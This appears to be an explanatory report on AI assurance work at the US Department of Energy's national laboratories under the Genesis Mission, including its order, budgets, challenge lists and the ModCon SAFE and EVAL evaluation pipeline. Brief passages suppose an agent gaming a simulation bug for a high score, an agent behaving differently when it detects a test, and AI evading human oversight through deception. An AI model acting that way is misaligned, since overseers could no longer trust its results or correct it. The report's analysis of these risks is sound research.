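# AI Assurance Research at the US Department of Energy's National Laboratories after the Genesis Mission

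## What does the Genesis Mission order the national laboratories to do?

The Genesis Mission is a US government program that applies artificial intelligence (AI) to scientific and engineering research. President Donald Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by Executive Order 14363 and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. Its central component is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared set of computers, data, models and robotic laboratories. Researchers will use the platform and AI agents (AI systems that use tools to take actions over several steps) to work on a list of national "challenges" from fusion power to childhood cancer. The Department of Energy (2025), in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, set the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Trump did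 not include that target in the order, but he did compare the effort to the Manhattan Project.

Scientists who use AI for part of their work need to know when to trust its output. AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that a system does what its makers intend, within known limits, in the setting where people use it. DOE's laboratories could do a great deal of this work under the Genesis Mission or hardly any, depending partly on what the order requires.

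### The laboratories and who pays them

DOE owns 17 national laboratories, and by its count the Mission can draw on roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Congress funds the laboratories mainly through DOE's yearly budget. Contractors, including universities, companies and nonprofit groups, run all but one of the laboratories for the department.

Ten of the laboratories, including Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, belong to DOE's Office of Science. They do mostly open research and run accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers that outside scientists can apply to use. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026), a short article that relays DOE's figures, reports that the ten had a combined operating budget of $9.8 billion and 28,445 staff, while the Office of Science received $8.4 billion. That office also funds university grants,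 so other parts of government and outside customers must cover a good part of the laboratories' spending.

Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Their main duty is maintaining the weapons stockpile, and much of their work is classified. The remaining four laboratories, including Idaho National Laboratory, the center of reactor research, serve DOE's energy and cleanup offices.

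This has two consequences for anyone looking for AI assurance. First, "safety" may not mean the safety of AI. When DOE launched the Mission, it promised AI systems for "safety and reliability", but the phrase referred to the nuclear stockpile. Second, less of the security-focused work will reach the public record, because NNSA will take up those challenges through a separate mechanism, outside the open competition for research money, according to DOE slides from March 2026. The two groups overlap, though. Livermore leads an openly funded project on proteins that bind rare metals, and software from Sandia and Los Alamos is going into the Platform.

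### Five kinds of work

Evaluation uses tests with defined tasks and scores to measure what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), the group of laboratories that builds the Mission's shared models, has a team named Model Evaluation. The Mission's research competition requires a different kind of evaluation. A small "Phase I" team receives $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, during which it must quantify the "AI advantage" of its new workflow. This figure indicates whether the AI helped, but it may provide very little information about how often the AI will be wrong on a problem unlike the ones in the trial.

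Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a model's predictions may be from the truth, and how often. If a model attaches a 90 percent interval to each prediction, the true value should fall inside the interval about nine times in ten. If it does so only six times in ten, the model is overconfident. Such estimates matter for Sandia's MALA software, a surrogate model, which is a fast learned approximation of a slow physical simulation. MALA approximates a standard method for computing the electronic structure of materials. The Department of Energy says on its web page about the challenges that the slow method is limited in practice to a few hundred atoms, and it reports MALA calculations on more than 100,000. Nobody can run the original simulation at that size to check the answer, so confidence in it has to come from an error estimate.

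Interpretability explains a model's outputs from its inputs or internal workings. In nuclear energy, for example, where Idaho leads the work, DOE has promised "explainable AI" for designing, licensing and running reactors. An operator whose computer model of the plant recommends a change would want to know which sensor readings led to the recommendation, and even a good error estimate would not show that.

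AI security protects an AI system, its data and its users against theft, tampering and attack. In an interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Darío Gil, the DOE Under Secretary for Science and director of the Mission, described how one team attacks the Platform's systems with AI, another defends them with AI, and both revise their work after each round. ModCon also has a team named Safety and Security.

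Misalignment research studies AI systems that pursue something other than what their developers or users intend. Los Alamos has built AI agents, called URSA, that could be subjects for this research. Given a broad scientific objective, they can plan the research, write and run code, search the web and propose hypotheses. Researchers have used them to design fuel capsules for fusion experiments. If told to find the capsule that scores best in simulation, such an agent could exploit a bug in the simulation code to get an excellent score without finding a better capsule. URSA is an example of a system that misalignment researchers could study, but building it was not itself misalignment research.

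These five overlap, but none can substitute for another. Security work mostly assumes an adversary outside the system, while misalignment research looks for faults in the system's own goals. Uncertainty quantification needs a right answer to check against at least some of the time, and a research plan written by an agent may not have one. A surrogate model with accurate error bars can still leak classified data. A single count of "AI safety" projects across all five would therefore hide most of what a reader wants to know.

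### The order, section by section

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gives the national laboratories no direct instructions. It assigns nearly all of its duties to the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, or to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. It mentions the laboratories as owners of supercomputers and robotic equipment and as hosts for trainees, and their obligations come through DOE.

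Section 1 gives the purpose, which is to win a "race for global technology dominance" in AI by training scientific models on federal data and building agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Section 2 makes the Secretary responsible for implementation and the science adviser responsible for general leadership across agencies. Section 3 establishes the Platform, with six components:

1. high-performance computing, including the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud systems;
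2. frameworks for AI modeling and analysis, including agents that explore designs, evaluate experimental outcomes and automate workflows;
3. computational tools such as predictive models, simulations and design optimizers;
4. foundation models (large models that users adapt to many tasks) for particular scientific fields;
5. secure access to datasets, whether open, federal, proprietary or synthetic;
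6. tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI directs or assists.

Section 4 requires the Secretary to draw up at least 20 challenges of national importance, in fields including manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors, and to revise the list every year. Section 5 covers cooperation with other agencies and with companies, including rules on intellectual property, data access and the vetting of users. Section 6 requires an annual report to the President. Section 7, which is standard legal text, makes everything in the order subject to the money that Congress provides. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, concluded at the time that an executive order can assign and coordinate duties but cannot itself create new funding or legal authority.

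The order gives most deadlines as a number of days from 24 November 2025, which produces this calendar.

| Days | Due date | Duty of the Secretary of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available to the Mission |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and model assets; plan, with cybersecurity measures, how to add outside datasets |
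| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" of the Platform for at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Submit the first annual report |

DOE showed the Platform in a recorded video at the Mission's summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, a month before the order's 21 August date. Some attendees were disappointed to get a recording. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes one login for every partner institution, a gateway to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), simulation agents, laboratory datasets and tools that users can extend. The article does not use the order's term "initial operating capability" or name any challenge for which the Platform was being used. The order required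 the Secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" the capability, and only if money allowed. DOE's page on the challenges now describes researchers using the URSA agents on the Platform for challenge work. That would seem to satisfy the order, but the page does not establish that they were doing so by 21 August.

Section 6 requires an annual report to the President, submitted through the science adviser and the White House budget office. No copy appears to be public, and the order does not require anyone to publish it. The documents released around the due date are separate from this report. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), published on the day the report was due, summarizes the year's results, and Gil's office put out a progress report and a letter to the research community at about the same time.

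### What the order contains on trust in AI

The order does not contain the words "safety", "trustworthy", "interpretability", "reliability" or "uncertainty". "Alignment" occurs once, in section 4, where it means agreement between the challenge list and the administration's research priorities; "aligned" and "aligning" also concern programs and objectives. "Evaluation" occurs once, in the heading of section 6, where it refers to evaluating the Mission. The verb "evaluate" appears in the description of the Platform, where the AI agents evaluate the experiments.

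The order does, by contrast, address security throughout. The Platform must meet federal standards for classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. The plan for bringing in outside data must include cybersecurity measures proportionate to risk. Outside collaborators must accept uniform and stringent rules on access, and the Secretary must set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting" of users. AI security is the only one of the five kinds of work that the order plainly requires, and its security requirements focus on controlling who gets access.

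Two smaller provisions relate more directly to the reliability of the AI. The initial data and model assets must come with provenance tracking, a record of where each came from, which is needed to work out why a model learned something false. The July review of robotic laboratories had to cover the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed experiments. The order doesn't specify those standards, but they could include rules for when a machine must stop and wait for a person.

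The order's omissions are limited evidence of its priorities, because an executive order is a short document about who does what, and DOE formed evaluation and safety teams although the text did not tell it to. The reporting duty is better evidence, because it sets what the Secretary must account for each year. The report must cover the Platform's status, the integration of the laboratories, user engagement, research outcomes, partnerships, and any further powers or support the Mission needs. It does not have to cover errors, failed predictions or incidents. A laboratory that showed a widely used model to be unreliable could perhaps report this as a research outcome, but the order does not require anyone to ask for it.

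Gil told FedScoop in February 2026 that discussion of the Genesis Mission was sometimes "overly centric on the AI", when the point was AI for science and engineering. This emphasis makes sense as a way to win over physicists and chemists, but it treats AI as an instrument and leaves research into AI's own faults with no obvious sponsor.

### The two lists of challenges

DOE published its first list of challenges on 12 February 2026 in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). The 26 challenges cover energy, discovery science and national security. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, judged that DOE had drawn them largely from research already under way at the laboratories. It also objected to the number of challenges, noting that the Manhattan Project had a single goal.

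None of the 26 challenge titles in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* is about the reliability of AI. One contains the word "safety", but it refers to the nuclear weapons enterprise. Another concerns data centers, meaning the buildings and electricity that AI needs. The list's format may be part of the reason. Each entry states a problem, then an "AI Solution", then why DOE is the right body to attempt it and what the country would gain, so there is no heading under which AI's own failures would naturally go.

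Some of the descriptions touch on trust. The nuclear-energy entry includes a promise of explainable AI and "human-in-the-loop workflows", in which a person stays involved in the decisions. Its numerical targets are a schedule at least twice as fast and operating costs cut by more than half, with no target for the quality of the explanations. The fusion entry includes physics-constrained digital twins (computer replicas of a physical system) for studying how a plant might fail. DOE's March slides group the AI approaches in the whole document under eight headings. Reliability is a stated aim of only one, physics-informed AI, which builds known physical laws into a model so that its predictions cannot contradict them. This is a real but partial contribution to assurance, because a prediction can obey every conservation law and still be wrong.

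The competition for research funding had 21 topics, 17 of them drawn from the 26 challenges. DOE omitted the buildings challenge and eight on nuclear security and nuclear research, and added four topics that cut across fields. One of the four, cybersecurity for AI-driven science workflows, was the closest topic in either list to research on the trustworthiness of AI.

In July 2026 other agencies joined, and the list grew to 33 entries. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) describes some entries as subsets of old ones and others as wholly new. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) names 18 of the 33. Seven have the same or nearly the same title as in February, including the electric grid, microelectronics, autonomous laboratories and the attribution of nuclear material. Two more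 look like broader versions of old entries, with buildings expanded to infrastructure and biotechnology to industrial biology. The other nine are new at least in name. Four of these are medical (chronic disease, childhood cancer, drug discovery and veterans' health), and the rest cover natural resources, weapons components, space data, the prediction of living systems, and biological threats.

None of the 18 concerns the reliability of AI either, though the weapons entry comes close to requiring it. The Pentagon and NNSA intend to combine validated simulations with AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Certification is a form of assurance, but the description doesn't cover how anyone would certify the agents themselves.

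The White House release does not include fifteen of the 33, so the finding for July is weaker than the one for February. Most of the fifteen are probably older entries. NASA announced at least one further priority, systems for operating in crowded space that must "work together reliably", but this refers to the reliability of spacecraft and their communications. The list now also uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where DOE used to write "AI", but the projects are the same.

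### The first year in dates and sums

- **24 November 2025.** Trump signs the order.
- **December 2025.** DOE awards more than $320 million, most of it for building the Platform and its models, and names 24 companies as collaborators.
- **12 February 2026.** DOE publishes the 26 challenges.
- **17 March 2026.** DOE opens a competition worth $293 million, the Genesis Mission Request for Applications (RFA), with the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026).
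- **22 July 2026.** DOE selects 278 project teams, as the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) records. On the same day it shows the Platform video, and the White House announces more than $5 billion in commitments across agencies.
- **October 2026.** DOE awards $159 million to 12 larger "Phase II" projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026).
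- **24 November 2026.** DOE marks the anniversary with a count of 297 projects at 369 institutions.

These sums cannot be added into a single budget. The $320 million and the $293 million are DOE research money, most of it from the department's regular appropriations. The $5 billion includes research awards, but the White House presented it together with datasets and facilities that agencies will contribute, and some of it is for future years. The Pentagon's share, for instance, was a little over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that Congress had not yet passed fiscal 2027 funding for the Mission, and that DOE and its laboratories were still operating at the previous year's funding level under a stopgap law due to expire on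 11 December.

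## What AI assurance research did the laboratories do before November 2025?

The laboratories were checking computer predictions long before they worked on modern AI. The three weapons laboratories in particular have spent about thirty years working out how far to trust a simulation when they cannot test the real thing. DOE's AI programs later adopted the vocabulary and some of the methods of that work.

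### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

The United States stopped explosive testing of nuclear weapons in 1992, but Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia still had to assess every year whether the weapons would work. DOE therefore built up the stockpile stewardship program, which relies on supercomputer simulations, data from old tests, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Because so much depended on the simulations, the laboratories needed formal ways to check them.

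Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that those equations describe the real world well enough for the intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much error may remain.

Suppose engineers want to know how fast a capsule will hit the ground under a parachute. They model its speed v with the equation dv/dt = g − kv², where g is gravitational acceleration and k measures drag, and a program solves the equation in small time steps. This equation has an exact solution, so the engineers can verify the program by comparing its output with it. They also check that the error shrinks at the expected rate when they shorten the steps. With the simplest method, halving the step should roughly halve the error, and if it doesn't, the code probably has a bug.

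To validate the model, they drop real capsules and measure their speeds. A program that solves its equation perfectly can still fail this test, for instance if the equation leaves out the swinging of the parachute. They also estimate the uncertainty in the prediction. If measurements put k between 0.09 and 0.11 per meter, the capsule's final speed, √(g/k), should be between 9.4 and 10.4 meters per second.

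The weapons laboratories also compare the uncertainty with the margin, the distance between the predicted value and the point of failure. They call this the quantification of margins and uncertainties. If the capsule can survive 12 meters per second, the margin is about 2.1 meters per second and the uncertainty about 0.5, a ratio of roughly four. If the ratio were near one, the capsule might break. The method works only if the laboratories have found the important sources of error, because the ratio doesn't account for any they missed.

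### What carries over to machine learning

Validation carries over most easily. Developers of a surrogate model hold some simulation results out of training and compare the model's predictions with them.

Verification applies only partly to neural networks. A network's weights do not solve a stated equation, so there is no exact solution to compare them with. Engineers can still verify the simulation that produced the training data and check whether the network's predictions obey known laws such as the conservation of mass.

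Uncertainty quantification carries over from physics codes to AI models on one condition. In conformal prediction, developers set aside some cases that the model has not seen and record its error on each. With 99 such cases and a target of 90 percent, they take the 90th smallest error and extend an interval by that amount on either side of each new prediction. (In general the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for n cases and an accepted miss rate α.) On average, the interval will contain the true value at least 90 percent of the time, however opaque the model is, provided that the new cases come from the same statistical population as the old ones. Scientists looking for a new alloy usually want predictions outside that population, where the guarantee no longer holds. A physics code also becomes less reliable outside its tested range, but the conservation laws in it still hold there.

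General-purpose language models cause two further difficulties. First, validation is always relative to an intended use, and a chatbot has no single one. Second, an AI agent might pick up signs that it is in a test and act differently. The older tradition has no method for this, because a physics code gives the same answer whether or not anyone is checking it.

The NNSA laboratories had begun to adapt their methods by the time of the Genesis Mission. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), published in October, a month before Trump's order, reports that NNSA was investing in the mathematical foundations for verifying and validating AI results. It also lists the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, a scheme for rating AI systems in high-consequence work on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Sandia had published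 a similar scheme for rating simulations in 2007, so this is probably the clearest inheritance from the older tradition. The ratings show users how much evidence exists for a system, but the evidence itself has to come from other work.

### The main AI efforts, 2018 to 2025

| Effort | Date | Laboratories | Money | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop reports | 2018–2024 | Many | None for research | Complete |
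| Duties under Executive Order 14110 | From October 2023 | Testbeds at seven | None in the order | Order revoked; DOE still lists the work |
| FASST initiative | From May 2024 | All 17, as planned | Up to $2.4 billion a year proposed | Lapsed without its own funding |
| AI for Science awards | September 2024 | Oak Ridge in six of 11 projects, with others | $68 million | Could run into 2027 |
| Computing research portfolios | September 2024 | Laboratory-led | $87 million | Unclear |

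### The workshop reports

DOE often begins a research program by gathering scientists to write down what they need. It did this for machine learning in early 2018, and the resulting report, *Basic Research Needs for Scientific Machine Learning*, appeared in February 2019. The report set six priorities. Three were foundational requirements that models respect scientific knowledge, give interpretable results, and be robust. The other three were uses, namely the analysis of large datasets, better simulation, and automation. Two or three of the six priorities concerned trust, depending on how one counts.

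The laboratories followed this with four "AI for Science" town halls in 2019, which drew more than 1,000 participants, and more workshops in 2022. The reports from these later events focused more on what AI could do for each science. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America's Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* lists another laboratory report, on long-term opportunities and challenges in AI for energy, among the products of the 2023 executive order.

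Argonne also helped to start the Trillion Parameter Consortium, a group outside DOE's own programs. Announced in November 2023, it was an international network of laboratories, universities and companies that wanted to build very large AI models for science. The consortium's *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models* lists, among the challenges ahead, developing "deep evaluation platforms" to assess how well models learn scientific tasks and how far users can trust them. Despite the title, the consortium committed only to building a research community, coordinating projects and creating a network of resources, and not to producing tests or standards.

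### DOE's duties under the 2023 order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which gave DOE its most specific assurance task up to then. Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to plan AI testbeds and model evaluation tools. The Secretary then had to carry out the plan as far as the law and available money allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to detect outputs that could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to work for "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, not only for the models of 2023. The Secretary had to develop guardrails against the same threats as well.

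On the day of the deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that DOE had developed and expanded the testbeds and tools. Three months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) added that DOE had already used them to test models' risk to nuclear security. Both statements came from the administration that had issued the order. They are decent evidence that the tools existed, but much weaker evidence of how well the tools worked.

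The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* counts dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories. Most of the page concerns new computer hardware, so treating the testbeds as seven centers of AI evaluation would greatly overstate the effort. The machines range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes, and researchers use them to try out chips from companies such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. DOE teams also use them for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The laboratories are well placed for this because they can run large models next to sensitive or classified data.

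Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. DOE lost the legal duty, but it does not seem to have stopped the work:

- In October 2025 the Department of Energy's strategy still counted AI testbeds at seven facilities.
- NNSA still had its nuclear red-teaming capability, with which it studies how a model could help a terrorist group or a state to develop a first nuclear weapon.
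- Livermore had an AI Assurance Testbed under the leadership of DOE's energy-cybersecurity office. Its staff test models for vulnerabilities, for robustness against hostile inputs, and for suitability in critical energy applications. ExecutiveGov's *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* describes its subject as the cybersecurity and reliability of models in the energy sector.

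DOE's public description of its role has also changed very little. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a slide deck from that September, lists DOE's tasks in managing AI risk, including testbeds, tests for weapons and cyber threats, a research network on privacy, and "understanding model thresholds and performance". The U.S. Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?*, as it stood in November 2026, has nearly the same list, with an identical phrase about thresholds. This is weak evidence about scale, because a web page can stay up after the work it describes has ended. The laboratories' part in TRAINS, the interagency taskforce that has tested AI models for national-security risks since November 2024, is better evidence, and a later section covers it.

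DOE coordinated this work through its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which it set up in December 2023 because Biden's order required such an office. The American Institute of Physics reported that the office became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps in the November 2025 reorganization. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum would lead DOE's work on AI and supercomputing.

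DOE's rules for its own use of AI were unfinished at that point. Its strategy lists standardizing risk evaluation across the department as an objective, which implies that offices and laboratories were still evaluating risk in different ways. Another objective is to define precisely the exemption for AI research in the White House's rules on federal use of AI. The scope of that exemption matters a great deal at the laboratories, where much of the AI work is research. If it is wide, DOE may never apply the checks it uses for office tools to an agent that runs experiments.

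### FASST

DOE planned its own large AI program, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Deputy Secretary David Turk announced it on 7 May 2024 and described a model that would do for physics and chemistry what ChatGPT does for English, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). The roadmap followed on 16 July.

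FASST had four parts. DOE would turn its classified and unclassified scientific data into AI-ready datasets, build the next generation of AI supercomputers, train what the department's slides call "safe, secure, trustworthy science-based models", and apply those models, partly through laboratories where robots carry out experiments.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) links trust to building models, because DOE would learn how AI systems behave at scale by training frontier-scale systems itself. There is a good argument for this, since researchers who train a model can inspect its data, weights and intermediate versions, whereas outside evaluators often see only its answers. The weakness is that safety knowledge would have been a by-product of a program that people would judge by its progress on batteries and drugs.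 The announcement mentions safety and trustworthiness repeatedly but sets no target for either.

FASST never received the funding proposed for it. Axios described a budget request of $455 million as a starting point. Utility Dive reported that a bipartisan bill would authorize $2.4 billion a year for five years, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. In September 2024 DOE was still describing FASST in its slides as "a proposed initiative" and asking the public for ideas by 11 November. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, noted that month that FASST had no schedule because it had no funding. DOE's old web address for FASST now leads to a general page on "Super Intelligence", which does not mention it.

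Several of FASST's ideas outlasted it. In July 2025 Congress directed DOE to have the laboratories prepare their scientific data for AI as part of the American Science Cloud (AmSC), the computing and data environment on which the Genesis platform now runs. The Platform in Trump's order has much the same parts as FASST would have had, but not the aim of safe and trustworthy AI. Nobody had funded that part of FASST, so the omission ended no project, but it removed a stated aim to which outsiders could have held DOE.

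### The awards of 2024

On 5 September 2024, DOE announced $68 million for 11 AI research projects of up to three years, divided into 43 awards (U.S. Department of Energy, *Department of Energy Announces $68 Million in Funding for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Only $20 million came from that year's budget, and the other $48 million depended on later decisions by Congress.

The competition had five areas: foundation models for computational science, automation of laboratory work, AI for scientific programming, privacy-preserving training, and energy-efficient AI. None was devoted to reliability, although the DOE official in charge, Ceren Susut, said the research would make scientific AI more trustworthy and more energy efficient.

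Oak Ridge led or co-led six of the projects, and those six covered all five areas. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL projects included in $67 million from DOE for AI* lists their titles (it rounds the total differently). Two concern AI tools for writing and tuning supercomputer software, one energy-efficient learning, one a foundation model for science, and one the prediction and control of complex systems. The sixth, under Olivera Kotevska, has "trustworthy" in its title and concerns federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. This protects the data but does not establish whether the model's predictions are right.

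Judging by their titles, one of the six Oak Ridge projects concerned trust, and none was mainly about the accuracy of AI. Titles are a crude guide, since a project on predicting complex systems could well include uncertainty quantification, and the other five projects in the round may differ. This is too little evidence to estimate how much of the money went to reliability, but reliability was not among the things DOE had asked for.

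Ordinary laboratory funding may have paid for more of that research. In the same month, DOE gave nine awards totaling $87 million to laboratory-led portfolios in applied mathematics, computer science, advanced computing and testbeds, with a significant focus on AI, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Science Selections from Funding Opportunity Announcements* (2024). DOE's applied mathematicians have long worked on uncertainty quantification, so some of the money probably supported that work.

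The AI competitions then paused. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Topical Funding Opportunity Awards* lists seven AI-for-Science rounds from the Office of Science in 2025, all dated December, after Trump's order. Using the first eleven months of 2025 as the baseline would therefore make the increase in every kind of AI research under the Genesis Mission, including assurance, look larger than using 2024 would.

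### Did any of it concern misalignment?

None of these programs was about misalignment, so they had no misalignment budget for the Genesis Mission to cut. Individual scientists may have studied it with other funding, and laboratory centers such as Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research, which opened in 2023, worked on related problems.

Biden's order came closest to assigning research on loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It defined a class of dangerous general-purpose models by three examples of what they might do: help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example fairly describes loss of control, but section 4.1(b) of the order, which set DOE's minimum list of threats, left it out. Although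 DOE was free to go beyond the minimum, the nuclear tests it reported dealt with what a malicious person could do with a model. A model could pass such a test because it knows nothing useful about bombs and still pursue a goal that its developers did not intend.

In its slides on FASST, DOE promised that building large models would help researchers "predict and manage emergent behaviors", meaning behaviors that appear as a model grows although nobody designed them. Some of these could be forms of misalignment. FASST received no funding, so DOE never had to decide which behaviors it meant.

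By October 2025 the department was planning for AI systems that act on their own. Its strategy calls for human oversight and "suitable fail-safes" in high-impact applications, and it promises rigorous evaluation of autonomous safety and security decisions "as capabilities advance". Fail-safes limit the damage when a system misbehaves for any reason, so they would also help against a misaligned agent. But the department had not yet assigned anyone to study why an agent might misbehave or how to detect when it hides its misbehavior.

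## What safety and evaluation tools is the Genesis platform building, and what would they catch?

DOE assigned some laboratory scientists to check AI systems under the Genesis Mission. The clearest examples are SAFE and EVAL, the safety and evaluation groups in ModCon, the consortium that builds the Mission's shared models.

### ModCon and the American Science Cloud

The Department of Energy announced the first round of Genesis awards on 10 December in *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). The American Institute of Physics reported that Argonne received $30 million for ModCon and four laboratories received $40 million for AmSC. The two awards make up a little over a fifth of the round's $320 million.

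Researchers reach the Platform through AmSC, where they can search for datasets, move files between laboratories, run AI models and start jobs on supercomputers. AmSC also manages their permissions. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists 17 infrastructure partners, from the supercomputing centers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley to a digital twin of a fusion machine at General Atomics. ModCon supplies many of the tools that run on the Platform. According to the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data*, ModCon's research software moves onto AmSC through a shared process and becomes a supported service. A safety check that wasn't moved onto AmSC would probably reach only the teams that looked for it.

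Rick Stevens of Argonne directs ModCon, and Court Corley of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is his deputy. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), a slide deck from April, divides the consortium into four core teams:

- Baseline AI R&D (BASE) builds the shared AI software, under Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley and Nathan Hodas of PNNL.
- Best Practices for Scientific Workflows (BPSW) collects and teaches ways of using AI in research.
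- Data Brokers and Standards (DBS) finds, documents and prepares datasets.
- IP and Partnership Formation (IPPF) writes the agreements under which companies and laboratories work together.

SAFE and EVAL are two of the six groups inside BASE. The other four build agents, data pipelines, models that reason over several kinds of data, and "self-improving" models.

All of these serve "model teams", which build AI for particular sciences. *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) lists 16 early teams, whose subjects include fusion, light sources, combustion, quantum magnets and critical minerals. Some teams have goals that would make errors serious. For example, Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes a team called Prometheus that wants AI to design, manufacture and operate nuclear reactors "with minimal human intervention".

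The electric grid team makes the most explicit promise about trust. It plans to combine more than 200 terabytes of grid data and release a large foundation model that respects the physics of power systems. PNNL, which takes part in six of the early projects, says its share of the grid work includes AI assurance, cybersecurity and model interpretability. It makes no such promise for the other five. Two of those include verifying the software and quantum algorithms that the AI produces, but this doesn't establish when the AI itself is reliable. PNNL doesn't describe the assurance tests for the grid model, so it is hard to judge how substantial the promise is.

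### How large are SAFE and EVAL?

DOE has not published a budget for either group, so the staff lists are the best available measure of their size. The April slides name eight people on SAFE, from PNNL, Oak Ridge and Jefferson Lab, and nine on EVAL, plus three liaisons from other teams. Together the two groups make up more than a third of BASE's 46 named members and nearly a fifth of the about 90 people named in BASE, BPSW and DBS.

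If ModCon's $30 million were divided in proportion to the names listed on the slide, the two groups would receive at most $5 million or $6 million. That is a rough guess, because a person listed may work full-time or one afternoon a week. Several people clearly divide their time. Hodas leads SAFE and co-leads BASE, and Neil Getty of Argonne appears in EVAL, the multimodal reasoning group and BPSW.

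FedScoop reported that all 278 project teams chosen in July, from 342 institutions, would get access to the Platform, many more teams than the early group. That is about 35 teams for each member of SAFE, which helps explain why the group has tried to automate its reviews.

DOE's web page on ModCon lists "independent scientific evaluation" among the things the commercial market is unlikely to supply at the breadth, openness and assurance DOE needs. EVAL is independent of the companies that sell AI models, but less independent of ModCon's own models, because Wild leads EVAL and co-leads the team that builds much of the software EVAL would have to judge.

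### The SAFE pipeline, step by step

SAFE's main product is a set of AI agents that examine a model and write a report for its developers. DOE's slides describe the following sequence.

1. The model team hands over its artifacts. These can include the source code, notes on the design, training method and purpose, instructions for running the model, its architecture and weights, and sample inputs with their outputs.
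2. A fingerprinting agent uses language models to turn this material into a structured dossier, which the later agents read.
3. An uncertainty agent makes a baseline estimate of how far the model's predictions can be trusted.
4. Red-team agents look for vulnerabilities and exploit them, while blue-team agents defend the model.
5. An explainability agent helps the team to understand how the model gets from given inputs to its outputs.
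6. The team receives a report with suggested actions.

Developers can run the agents from a laptop, on the command line or inside a code editor. A project can also have them run automatically whenever someone changes the code, so that developers can concentrate on what the model does. A third option is to run them inside the team's testing environment, which DOE expects to give more realistic results.

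DOE doesn't specify the methods behind each step. For the uncertainty step, developers commonly train several copies of a model from different starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. For explainability, they can change one input at a time and record how much the prediction changes. If a grid model's predictions barely change when a major transmission line goes out of service, an engineer would want to know before relying on the model.

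Much depends on the dossier's accuracy. If a team trained a model on temperatures up to 400 degrees and the fingerprinting agent wrongly recorded 600, the uncertainty agent could treat a prediction at 550 degrees as routine, although that temperature is outside the model's training range. DOE's slides do not mention a person checking the dossier, though the model team could presumably do so.

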